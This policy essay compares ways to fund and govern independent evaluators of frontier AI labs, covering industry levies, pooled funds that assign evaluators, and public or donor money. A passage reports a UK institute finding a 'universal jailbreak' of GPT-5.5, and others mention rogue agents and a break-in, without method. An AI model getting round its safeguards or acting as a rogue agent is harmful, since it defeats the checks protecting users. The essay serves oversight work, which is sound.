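*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, offers the most useful criticism of the FINRA model. It argues that a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer, but that its design will decide whether anyone trusts it. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published the paper on 23 July, before SAFA had a name. Two of the writers had been senior government advisers on AI, one at the National Security Agency and the other at the federal standards institute.

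One concern is that labs funding their own evaluators would resemble the issuer-pays model of credit ratings, which lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. On this view, an independent majority on the board is only a partial answer, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. This "composition drift" can lead the board to pay less attention to the public's priorities even though the allocation of seats stays the same on paper.

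Kahn describes complaints of this kind about FINRA. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so for high-risk firms, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault. Even so, its complaint is about leniency towards a whole class of firms, which a fixed levy would not prevent.

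Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three parts and finance each separately. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Labs would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that maintains common AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights nonprofit.

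The division addresses the labs' collective influence where it is most dangerous, since labs that pay the people who set a pass mark may get a lower one. Paying for a server gives them little say over the results of tests run on it. But the plan is vaguer about who would pay the evaluators, and money with no connection to AI companies may be hard to find, given the ties between labs and charities that Bak-Coleman mapped.

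Their second remedy is a single agreement in which a lab promises both several years of funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally. At present a lab can keep paying, and look cooperative, while it gives evaluators less and less to examine. Under a joint agreement, it couldn't quietly withdraw one without breaching its promise on the other. This would be a clear improvement on a levy that bought no access, but the agreement would still need a penalty for breach and a rule for what happens when it expires, and Nguyen and colleagues specify neither.

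Some of their other proposals also affect the budget. They want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, because officials in Brussels or Tokyo may not accept verdicts from a body that American companies finance. They also want protected funding for assessing effects on privacy and other rights, which labs would have little reason to pay for voluntarily. Tech Policy Press's review, *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, raises the related concern that the FARO would let Google help define which harms count as AI problems.

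### How defenders reply

In a July discussion of the FARO on *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast, Kevin Frazier asked Google's Kent Walker whether big technology companies were simply building a "regulatory moat" with little public oversight (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Walker agreed that designers should learn from the boards and incentives of earlier bodies. He mainly argued that models change every few months, so the people who write the standards must work close to the technology, and that industry money lets a body hire them at market rates. He added that the FARO would complement the government's classified testing, which would continue.

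Walker gives a good reason for the industry to pay and to lend its expertise, but he doesn't explain why it should also have a say over the budget. These roles can be separated. For example, engineers from the labs could help write a test while independent governors decided how much to spend on running it.

Thomas addresses capture more directly, arguing that every system of regulation faces it, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby in private. A supervised body would move some of that influence into a public process with comments and appeals. The supervisor could also demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the members' version was inadequate. That threat is probably the strongest protection in his design against labs that all prefer a lenient standard, provided the government of the day is willing to carry it out.

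He also argues that a small membership has both drawbacks and advantages. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have a dozen, each of them powerful. But a supervisor and the press can watch a dozen companies closely, which makes misconduct harder to hide than it is among thousands of brokers. He thinks rivalry among the members should help too.

Thomas responds to the moat objection by saying that compliance would cost little compared with the billions that a frontier model already requires. That addresses the concern about expense, but Gomez's complaint was about who writes the rules. Independent governors and public comment address that complaint better than low compliance costs do.

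Defenders could also fairly object that separating everything would make the tests slower to revise. Hassabis expects to revise them about once a quarter at first, which would be difficult if one institution defined safety, a second maintained the equipment and a third ran the evaluations, each with its own budget. Thomas keeps these jobs in one body but has different people design the tests and examine the labs. His version would be quicker, but all the staff would depend on the same budget, so a cut meant to weaken the examiners would also affect the test designers.

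Some critics want the government to regulate directly instead of through an industry body. Axios reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models. Thomas concedes that Congress could give such an agency industry funding and freedom to hire experts. He doubts that Congress would, since it has repeatedly granted those features to supervised industry bodies but, by his account, has never granted the full set to a direct regulator.

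These replies are much weaker when applied to SAFA. In April Thomas wrote that statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight distinguish a proper SRO from voluntary self-regulation, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an existing association of labs, lacked all three. SAFA, as reported, would lack them too. Thomas suggests a way to start before Congress acts. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among the labs under the Defense Production Act, CAISI could approve their testing guidelines, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that followed them. The labs would then have a supervisor and a commercial reason to stay in the agreement, although a compulsory charge on compute providers would still require a law.

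## The case for a pooled fund that assigns evaluators to labs

A standards body funded by levies on the whole industry can still let each lab hire its own evaluator, as Google's FARO would. Supporters of a pooled fund think labs should pay for evaluations but not choose the evaluators or hold their contracts. Instead, an administrator would choose the evaluators and contract with them, using money from all the labs.

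Supporters of a pooled fund argue that labs should pay because they create the risks and profit from them. Kalkar and colleagues draw on the economics of safety regulation to add that a company doing something risky usually knows more about the danger than anyone else, yet may spend too little on understanding or reducing it. Charging the company for outside checks corrects some of that underspending and spares taxpayers the expense. Supporters would have the fund assign evaluators so that labs can't shop for a lenient one.

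### Where the idea came from

In AI policy, the proposal goes back at least to 2022, when *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues) compared 13 American audit schemes, from nursing-home inspections to organic food labels. Ten used third-party auditors. In six of the ten, the audited company chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. In the other four, a regulator chose the auditors, who were public employees. So none of the 13 had a neutral party choosing private auditors, as a pooled fund for AI would have to.

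Raji and colleagues concluded that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay. Their most direct evidence was a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, where environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them. They also cited, as warnings, the audits of two companies whose software screens job applicants. Pymetrics helped its auditors decide which questions to ask. HireVue controlled its audit's scope and publicity, and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results. Neither company had to alter a finding to get a useful report. Raji and colleagues wrote that an audit on such terms may be "functionally indistinguishable" from one that the company carries out on itself.

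### The clearinghouse proposal

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want Congress to create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, a federal body that would oversee AI auditing firms. They proposed it in a Federation of American Scientists memo published on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House Accord. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to developers, and use an industry fee to finance them, including firms new to the market.

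Garcia and Siegel Singh think Congress has to act because the Supreme Court has weakened the federal agencies that might otherwise do this work. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended courts' deference to agencies on unclear laws, and the later *Slaughter* decision made it harder to shield agency heads from the president. They conclude that agencies can no longer be relied on for neutral technical testing, but that Congress can still give them a useful role in supervising private auditors. However, a federal clearinghouse would face the same political pressure as the agencies, including over which auditor to assign to which lab.

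The fee is opt-in, which presumably makes the plan easier to pass. But a lab could withdraw after a harsh audit, as SAFA's founders apparently could, and go back to hiring its own auditor. Neutral assignment would therefore protect auditors only from labs that chose to stay in the plan.

An opt-in fee could work if membership brought a benefit that a lab would hate to lose. One model is Connecticut's pilot scheme for outside AI evaluation, which lets companies that pass use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A lab that expected many lawsuits might accept the risk of a bad report for that legal benefit. The benefit would have to be large, because the labs with most to fear from an audit have the strongest reason to stay out.

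### The compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment a legal duty. Their paper concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), the term used in recent US bills and laws for licensed or designated outside evaluators of AI. An oversight body would decide which evaluators qualified as IVOs and review their work, but would not evaluate AI itself. A separately governed fund administrator within that body would collect the money and select, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither labs nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. A publicly accountable institution would approve the administrator's budget and fees, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the American accounting board, and an outside auditor would check the accounts every year.

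The charge would depend on how much evaluation work each lab was likely to need, with published bands for the number of model families, the size of any changes and the complexity of the tests. That seems fair, because a lab with four model families needs more testing than a lab with one. But it also gives labs a reason to understate the size of their updates.

The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

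- core verification, for ordinary evaluations;
- a protected reserve, for repeat tests, retests and responses to incidents;
- shared methods and new entrants, for grants that support training, proficiency tests and methods that any evaluator can use;
- public reporting, for compiling findings from many evaluations;
- administration and oversight, for assignments, security, appeals and financial audits.

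The protected reserve is the most valuable of these. The administrator would release the money when documented triggers occurred, and neither the labs nor the original evaluator could veto its use. Without a reserve, an administrator that had already committed the year's budget would have to ask for more money just when an accident had made an investigation urgent. However, Kalkar and colleagues don't say how much of the fund should go into the reserve, and one serious incident might exhaust a small one.

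The four authors have a stake in this market. All are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, two also with Humane Intelligence and two with Civitaas Insights. Two of them organise a project to develop shared evaluation methods, the kind of work the third account would support. They also want the scheme to expand beyond frontier labs to companies that only use AI, which would bring evaluators many more assignments. The design should be judged on its merits, but labs could fairly ask for people with no prospect of bidding to settle the details.

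### One evaluation from levy to retest

Under the compulsory design, a lab that plans to release an AI agent for office work pays its levy at the start of the year, before anyone knows what the evaluation will find. If the lab refuses, the administrator can enforce the debt. The lab can't withhold the money after a bad report, although it may still dispute whether the new agent counts as a substantial change to an existing model.

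The administrator then invites bids. The lab can give technical advice on the invitation, and might use this to steer the work towards harmless questions, such as how the model answers in conversation rather than what it does with access to a computer. But the lab has no vote on the award. Each evaluator's bid is a plan stating the question, the exact version of the system, the methods and the evidence the evaluator will need. The evaluator must record the plan before testing begins and justify any later change, so the lab can't quietly negotiate a narrower scope once work has started.

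An allocation committee then compares the bids. Its members are chosen through an independent process, serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and recuse themselves when they have one. Suppose three evaluators bid $2 million, $4 million and $5 million, and the lowest bidder has no one who has tested agents. The committee rejects that bid on competence before it considers prices. The lab may lobby members privately, but fixed terms at least make it harder to get a strict member replaced. The committee's independence depends heavily on who appoints it, which Kalkar and colleagues do not specify.

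The lab can challenge the chosen evaluator if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't propose a replacement. The right to challenge is necessary, since the evaluator might own shares in a competitor, but a lab could also use it to challenge one evaluator after another until it got a lenient one. The design needs to add a deadline for challenges and a limit on their number.

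A lab could also manufacture a conflict of interest by giving a strict evaluator a small, unrelated consulting contract and later citing it as grounds for disqualification. Companies have used a similar tactic with law firms, consulting the best ones in town so that the other side can't hire them. A sensible rule would stop a lab from relying on a tie it created itself, and would require evaluators to turn down such contracts to remain eligible.

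During testing, the lab's main source of power is its control over access. It might withhold the agent's activity logs or deliver them a week before the deadline. Under the design, a lab that objects to a request must propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority makes a final and binding decision if the two sides can't agree. The evaluator may also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This second rule may prove more useful than arbitration, because it prevents a lab from passing by hiding its logs, even if the arbitrator is slow. The administrator pays the evaluator as it completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the verdict.

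The full report goes to the lab and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court where the lab needs to correct something. The public gets a shorter statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. The lab can reply with repairs or reasoned objections, but it can't suppress a finding, and unresolved disputes stay on the record. This protects the verdict well, but it would give outside researchers less to work with than METR's published reviews do, so they would have to trust the oversight body to notice a weak evaluation.

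Once the lab has documented its repairs, the evaluator tests again and looks for new faults that the repairs may have caused. If the lab still disputes a technical finding, the administrator can appoint a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work. The protected reserve pays the panel, so the lab can't win the dispute by making it too expensive to continue.

A lab might win a dispute by waiting. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading labs release a new model about every two months on average, so a dispute could outlast the model it concerns. In their design, an evaluation is also evidence for regulators, courts, insurers and buyers, and doesn't by itself block a release. The fund could protect an evaluator's honesty and still give the lab no reason to wait for the results, so a separate law would have to provide one.

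### Lottery, rotation, bidding or committee choice

A lottery is the hardest method to influence. Suppose eight evaluators qualify and two of them are unusually strict. A lab evaluated four times a year, with a new draw each time, has about a 68% chance of facing at least one of the strict evaluators. If the lab gets one of the two disqualified by creating a conflict of interest, the chance falls to about 46%, so a lottery depends heavily on the rules for getting onto the list. The drawback is that evaluators are chosen without regard to skill, so an expert in biological weapons might end up testing an agent's ability to break into computers.

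Rotation spreads the work evenly and prevents an evaluator from growing too comfortable with one lab. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which auditors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. But they describe the evidence for compulsory rotation as mixed. One study of accountants found few benefits from changing the partner in charge of an audit, although companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change, perhaps because the new partner looked at them afresh. An evaluator who leaves also takes knowledge of the lab's systems that may have taken months to acquire. And if the rotation order is public, a lab can time a release to get the evaluator it prefers.

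Competitive bidding gives evaluators a reason to improve their methods and makes prices visible. It also tempts them to promise too much work for too little money and then skimp on it. Kalkar and colleagues reduce this danger by comparing prices only among bids that are good enough, and by counting the quality of an evaluator's past work in the committee's later awards.

Having a committee choose the evaluator should produce the best match for each model, but it relies most on the judgement of a few people. They will probably come from the same small field as the bidders, and a lab can study their preferences.

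Combining the methods looks better than relying on any one of them. A committee could screen bidders for conflicts of interest and competence for the particular job, and a lottery could then choose among those who qualify. This would prevent the committee from favouring one evaluator and the lottery from assigning a biologist to a cybersecurity test. For continuous work inside a lab, the evaluator might stay for two or three years before a new draw, to give it time to learn the systems. Kalkar and colleagues allow for either transparent rotation or competitive selection among qualified bidders, so a lottery would be a modest change to their plan.

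### The credit-rating system that Congress almost created

The United States nearly adopted assignment for credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage-backed securities could go to another rating agency if the first refused a top grade. On 20 May 2010 the Senate passed a proposal, known as the Franken amendment, that would have ended this shopping around by assigning an agency to give each new security its first rating.

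The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the system in a Federal Register notice (2011). A bank would have had to apply to a new Credit Rating Agency Board, a self-regulatory organisation on which investors' representatives held a majority. The board would have considered choosing agencies by lottery or rotation, and would have given them more or less work according to their past performance. It could not have taken the bank's preference into account. An agency could have declined a job if it explained why in writing, and the board would then have picked another. The plan had no pooled fund, and agencies would have set their own fees unless the board decided that fees needed rules. Its main effect would have been to stop the bank that paid for a rating from choosing the agency.

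Congress then softened the proposal. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, required the SEC to study the conflicts of interest in ratings, the feasibility of assignment, possible ways of setting fees and any constitutional problems. The SEC had 24 months to report. It then had to establish an assignment system by rule, using the Senate's version unless it found a better one. But the text in the U.S. Code (2010) adds the words "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", which left the SEC a good deal of discretion.

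The staff gathered 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. Their report appeared on 18 December 2012, about five months late. The law firm Orrick summarised its three options as adopting assignment, changing an existing programme that helps agencies rate securities without being hired, or finding other ways to pay for ratings. The staff recommended holding a roundtable next. The SEC held it on 14 May 2013, according to its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* page, but never wrote the assignment rule.

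The staff had identified real weaknesses. A bank could still have bought extra ratings after the assigned one and kept shopping for a flattering grade. Some agencies might not have applied to take part. The staff also doubted that the system would change a market in which three agencies accounted for about 94% of outstanding ratings on these securities.

Industry opposition also persisted. DBRS, one of the smaller rating agencies, told the SEC that central hiring was neither necessary nor appropriate, even though assignment might have brought it more business. The Structured Finance Association (2021), a trade group, still strongly advised against assignment a decade later. The House Financial Services Committee Democrats' draft *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act* (2022) would have created the same board.

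Nobody tried assignment, so this history offers little evidence about whether it makes ratings more accurate, but it does suggest how a law for AI should differ. Congress would need to require that the fund be set up by a fixed date, instead of asking a regulator to decide whether it was appropriate. The law should also let a lab commission as many private tests as it likes, since some will find real faults, but a favorable second report shouldn't count towards a legal requirement or replace the assigned evaluator's public statement.

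### Skilled-person reviews in Britain

Britain has used a simpler arrangement for years. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a bank or other regulated firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, whom the law calls a "skilled person". The expert, often an accounting or consulting firm, might examine a bank's controls against money laundering. Either the FCA appoints the expert or the regulated firm does so with the FCA's approval. The regulated firm pays in both cases.

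A regulator can separate payment from selection without first building a pooled fund. A firm that has to pay for a review it didn't request, by an expert it didn't choose, has little control over that expert's fee. An AI regulator with similar powers could order a review of one lab after an incident and bill the lab. That would be much quicker to set up than an industry-wide levy.

Letting the firm appoint the expert is less reassuring. The regulator can reject an unsuitable expert, but the firm still chooses whom to propose, and an expert that sells other services to banks may want to stay on good terms with them. If American legislators copied the British system for AI, they would do better to copy only direct appointment by the regulator.

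Skilled-person reviews also depend on a regulator deciding that a particular firm needs one. Kalkar and colleagues say an AI version would need a defined threshold for ordering a review. They would use these reviews only for extra work, such as resolving a disputed finding, and would pay for them from the protected reserve instead of billing the lab. Using the reserve makes sense when the lab and the evaluator disagree in good faith. After a serious accident, however, billing the lab responsible seems fairer to its competitors and would leave the reserve intact. Routine evaluation, by contrast, has to happen before anyone has a reason for suspicion, and a levy gives it a steady income.

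### Objections and replies

The shortage of evaluators is the most immediate problem. Commenters warned the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration that too few people were qualified to evaluate AI systems, according to its *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024). Kalkar and colleagues add that the existing pool overlaps heavily with the labs' own staff and contractors. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further. If eight organisations could do a job, but three had ties to the lab and three others were busy, the administrator would have only two to draw from, and the lab would have a fair idea of who its evaluator would be even if the choice were made by lottery.

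A steady fund should attract more evaluators over time, because an organisation can hire and train people when it expects work the following year. Kalkar and colleagues also propose licensing evaluators for particular kinds of work, so that a small group expert in one risk could qualify without covering the others. Several groups could bid together, with one accountable for the result. These measures should work well by the late 2020s but would help less next year. An administrator starting now might have to begin with the few most dangerous kinds of capability and leave the labs to contract for the other evaluations themselves.

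Labs may also complain that a distant committee would match evaluators to models less well than their own engineers do. Screening bidders for competence before considering price addresses much of this concern, as does a lab's right to challenge an unqualified evaluator. The lab can also explain its systems to the committee while the invitation to bid is being written, without having a vote.

Security is a harder problem. Government clearance for secret information often takes months, much longer than the usual gap between releases, so evaluators would need to be cleared before an assignment came up. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body check evaluators and their staff, and that labs be allowed to show sensitive material in controlled environments that restrict copying. Nguyen and colleagues raise a larger worry that any central body with early access to every lab's models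 would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

The fund administrator can avoid most of that risk. It needs to know that an evaluator has finished a stage of the work, but not what the evaluator found, and Kalkar and colleagues would keep the findings from it. The oversight body is more exposed because it would receive the full confidential report on every lab. The most sensitive evidence could instead stay on each lab's premises, and inspectors could go there to read it. A single theft would then do less damage, but reviews would be slower.

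The last worry is that a fund would replace several powerful customers with one. An evaluator that depends entirely on assigned work has as much to lose by annoying the administrator as it once had by annoying a lab. The administrator could also push fees so low that good researchers left for the labs, or favour evaluators who shared its views on which risks matter. A single customer could therefore narrow the range of views in the field further. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and lab staff already move in the same circles and think alike.

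The design would limit this power through published rules, appeals and a separate body to judge the quality of evaluators' work. Other sources of money would limit it further. An evaluator with donations or government contracts can afford to lose an assignment, and can still publish its own research on public models if the administrator keeps passing it over. The administrator also lacks a lab's most obvious motive for leniency, because it has no model to sell. It can still be lazy, partisan or too friendly with the industry, and a mistake in its rules would affect every evaluation at once.

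Some critics agree about the problem but reject a pooled fund. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that labs should have to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would have their own capital at stake when they assessed a lab's risks. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses money, whereas a fund administrator that picks a careless evaluator may lose nothing. This is an advantage for accidents of moderate size, but it fades for the largest ones because a policy has a maximum payout. An insurer whose liability is capped at $5 billion has no more financial reason to look for a $500 billion disaster than for a $5 billion one. Insurers also need somebody to examine the models, and a lab that chooses its own insurer can look for one that asks few questions.

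## The case for public or philanthropic money

Direct contracts, industry levies and pooled funds all leave evaluators dependent on the labs' money, and some reformers object to that dependence itself. Frontier AI could harm people who have never used a lab's products, so these reformers think evaluators should answer to the public. In their view, evaluators should either take no money from the labs or receive it only through a public authority that sets the amount and controls the spending.

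### The argument for public control

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws on the history of finance to argue that a self-regulatory organisation could be one part of AI regulation, but never all of it. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes his conclusion that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework". Graham Steele is a former US Treasury official and a senior fellow at the institute, a progressive think tank. He worries that a hurried response to this year's incidents will lock in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense.

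Steele was building on *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026), an essay by the institute's president, Elizabeth Wilkins. She observes that AI companies are warning about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants public power and democratic oversight instead, with workers and civil society taking part.

Steele's position allows for a body like Google's FARO, provided a public regulator oversees it. The industry body's budget would then also matter less, because if the labs underfunded it, the regulator could still write the rules and examine the labs itself.

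Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, reaches a similar view at the Brookings Institution. His September article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, is about how to get labs to make decisions in the public interest. In 2024 he co-wrote Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, which called for enforceable safety standards for every company, because otherwise some would cut corners and leave society with the consequences. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the White House Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Public money alone wouldn't fix that, because even if the government paid for every audit under the Accord, the labs would still decide what the auditors looked at.

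In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) propose that Congress create a new expert agency. They compare American technology policy to old software patched too often, because the government keeps stretching laws written for other industries.

Taxpayers would not have to bear the whole cost of public funding. A government could tax the labs, put the money into its general budget and pay the evaluation body from there, so that the body's income did not depend on any lab's payment. It could also let the body keep a fee set by law, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with the fees it charges for drug reviews. The second method provides steadier income, but it brings back some of the dependence on labs that public funding is meant to remove.

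### What the government institutes can do

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded public evaluator, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is far smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, for 2024. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation, which is more than twice the British budget and twenty times the American one for 2024.

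A budget of $10 million is easy to cut, and labs can lobby the people who set it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million. The lobbying covered many issues, and there is no sign that either company used it against CAISI. Several labs even signed an open letter in October 2024 asking Congress to give CAISI's predecessor a permanent legal basis. But the institute had no power to block a release, so the labs had little to fear from it, and they might stop supporting it if it gained that power.

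Public bodies also pay much less than labs. Pay for most senior American civil servants is capped at a little under $200,000 a year, and the British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Labs pay experienced researchers several times as much. Some agencies are exempt from the normal limits, and a sense of public duty does attract people. But Alexander Berger, who runs the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, says the American and British institutes have both struggled to keep their staff.

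Governments also change what their institutes are for. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, now called CAISI. In April 2026, Transformer reports, the Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then changed its mind while he was already joining. It reportedly chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead.

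Elected governments are entitled to choose officials and priorities, and a critic of the revolving door might even welcome the decision about Burns. But a government has its own interests in AI. It buys the labs' products and may want its own country's labs to beat foreign ones. An institute inside a ministry that promotes the industry could face pressure to go easy on every domestic lab, even if it took no money from any of them.

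Public money does not buy access either. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the British institute rated it the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks. In only six hours, its testers also found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round all the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. The institute could not test the final version properly, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. A legal right to test the version on sale, rather than another £50 million a year, would have changed that.

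### METR's rules on money from labs

A donor-funded evaluator can pay more than a government and doesn't take orders from ministers. METR is the main example. Its staff page lists more than 30 people. It received its first large grant, about $17 million, through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organiser. METR lists many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation.

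METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations and for its general research and engineering. A lab could end this subsidy at any time.

METR has tightened its rule on individual donors. In an earlier fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation by a frontier lab's employees or at their direction. METR was right to drop the earlier limit, which was generous for an organisation that judges those employees' work.

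Some of METR's money is public. The British institute is among its donors, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. A government that can't match labs' salaries can therefore pay for expertise by funding an outside group with salaries that compete with the labs'.

Refusing fees makes it harder for METR to hire. Barnes explained that METR competes with labs for researchers and that its fundraising limits its hiring, especially as the labs raise their pay. By contrast, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from the evaluator Apollo Research, says evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. It is somewhat odd for charities to pay to find faults in the products of some of the world's most valuable companies. A levy would address Apollo's concern about pay, but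 METR could accept levy money only by relaxing its rule or by deciding that money from a public authority was no longer the labs' money.

### Whether donations are independent

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, published in the newsletter Inside the Black Box in June 2026, traced much of the money for AI safety research to one source, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving recommends grants funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The article estimates that it has directed about $336 million to the field since 2017, or 30 to 40% of traceable funding.

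Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The article found no evidence that he had influenced Coefficient's grants since then, but also nothing to prevent him from doing so.

The $336 million covers AI safety research of every kind, and only some of it went to groups that evaluate Anthropic. The article later gives the same figure as Coefficient's total giving to all causes since 2011, which can't be right. It also says that a pledge by Anthropic's founders, which it values at up to $37.8 billion, is roughly seven times Coefficient's past giving, but that is more than 100 times $336 million. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts total giving since 2014 at about $7 billion, which would make the pledge about five times past giving.

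One funder's decision can determine whether an organisation the size of Redwood Research succeeds or fails. Redwood, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in alongside METR, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. The fall may look worse than it was, because charities often record a grant covering several years as income in the first year. But in November 2025 Coefficient awarded Redwood $36.6 million, more than twelve times what Redwood had spent in 2024. METR is a poor example of such dependence. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) in 2022, and METR has since deliberately sought other donors.

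In an interview that TNW reports, Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He argued that philanthropy can build guardrails faster than government, and that nobody should want the labs regulating themselves. He is right about speed, since Redwood was ready to investigate within weeks of the break-in. But Redwood was examining OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, so a funder with ties to Anthropic might have more reason to welcome a harsh report than a mild one.

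Investors can also tie an evaluator to a lab. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which scores labs on their safety practices. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has also cut the company's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, so Tallinn's funding has not obviously made SaferAI lenient. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR some of its donations. METR's rule excludes people who work for labs, but someone who owns part of a lab may have a much larger financial stake in an evaluation than a junior engineer does.

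Better rules on donors would not remove social ties between evaluators and labs. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff.

Much more charitable money from AI is on its way. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a March 2026 essay on an effective altruism forum, asks what happens when donations from a lab's employees become the main income of the groups meant to oversee that lab. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees hold about $370 billion in assets intended for charity. Giving away 10% a year would amount to $37 billion. TNW points out that budgets for scrutinising AI would then rise and fall with AI share prices. If both companies lost half their value after a serious accident, annual giving at the same rate would drop to $18.5 billion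 when evaluators had the most to investigate.

An endowment would help with this. An evaluator that spends $20 million a year could run indefinitely on about $500 million if it drew 4% a year and held no AI shares. Because the donor would give all the money at once, they could not later threaten to withhold it. An endowment of that size is small compared with $37 billion a year, and a founder who wanted independent scrutiny could fund it without waiting for Congress.

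### Mixed funding at the Health Effects Institute

One body can also take both public and industry money. In the late 1970s American car makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each distrusted the other's research on exhaust fumes. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston. It has traditionally drawn about half of its core funding from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines.

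Two committees of outside scientists keep HEI's sponsors from influencing its findings. The Research Committee chooses and oversees studies. Once a study is finished, the Review Committee, whose members had no part in choosing or running it, assesses the results and writes a commentary. HEI publishes both the results and the commentary, whatever the findings. The sponsors can still influence which questions HEI studies, because they have a say in its long-term research plans.

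HEI's hardest test came after 1997, when the EPA set its first limits on fine particles in the air. The agency relied heavily on two studies that had found higher death rates where the air was dirtier, one of about 8,000 adults in six cities and the other of more than 500,000 people across the country. Industry groups and their allies in Congress attacked the studies and demanded the raw data, which the researchers had promised to keep confidential. The researchers and the EPA turned to HEI, which hired a team led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa to check the data and redo the analysis.

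Krewski's team reported in 2000 that the death rate in the dirtiest of the six cities was 28% higher than in the cleanest, close to the original study's 26%. The link between pollution and deaths remained when the team tried many other statistical methods, although it was stronger among less educated people. Car makers had paid for about half of HEI's core budget, yet the result supported tighter limits on pollution.

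Two years later, scientists at Johns Hopkins University discovered that a default setting in standard statistical software had inflated the results of a large study they had done for HEI. The estimated rise in daily deaths for each step up in particle pollution fell from 0.41% to 0.27%, and to 0.21% with a different method. Industry critics used the error to question the case for regulation. HEI had the affected studies reanalysed and the new results reviewed, and published them in 2003. They still showed an effect, though a smaller one.

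HEI's findings on diesel have disappointed both of its sponsors. In 1999 an HEI panel judged the available studies of workers too weak for calculating how much diesel exhaust raises the risk of lung cancer, which was unhelpful to regulators. By 2015 better studies of miners and truck drivers existed, and a new HEI panel concluded that regulators could use both to estimate the risk, although trade associations, including the engine makers' own, had paid for reanalyses that questioned the study of miners.

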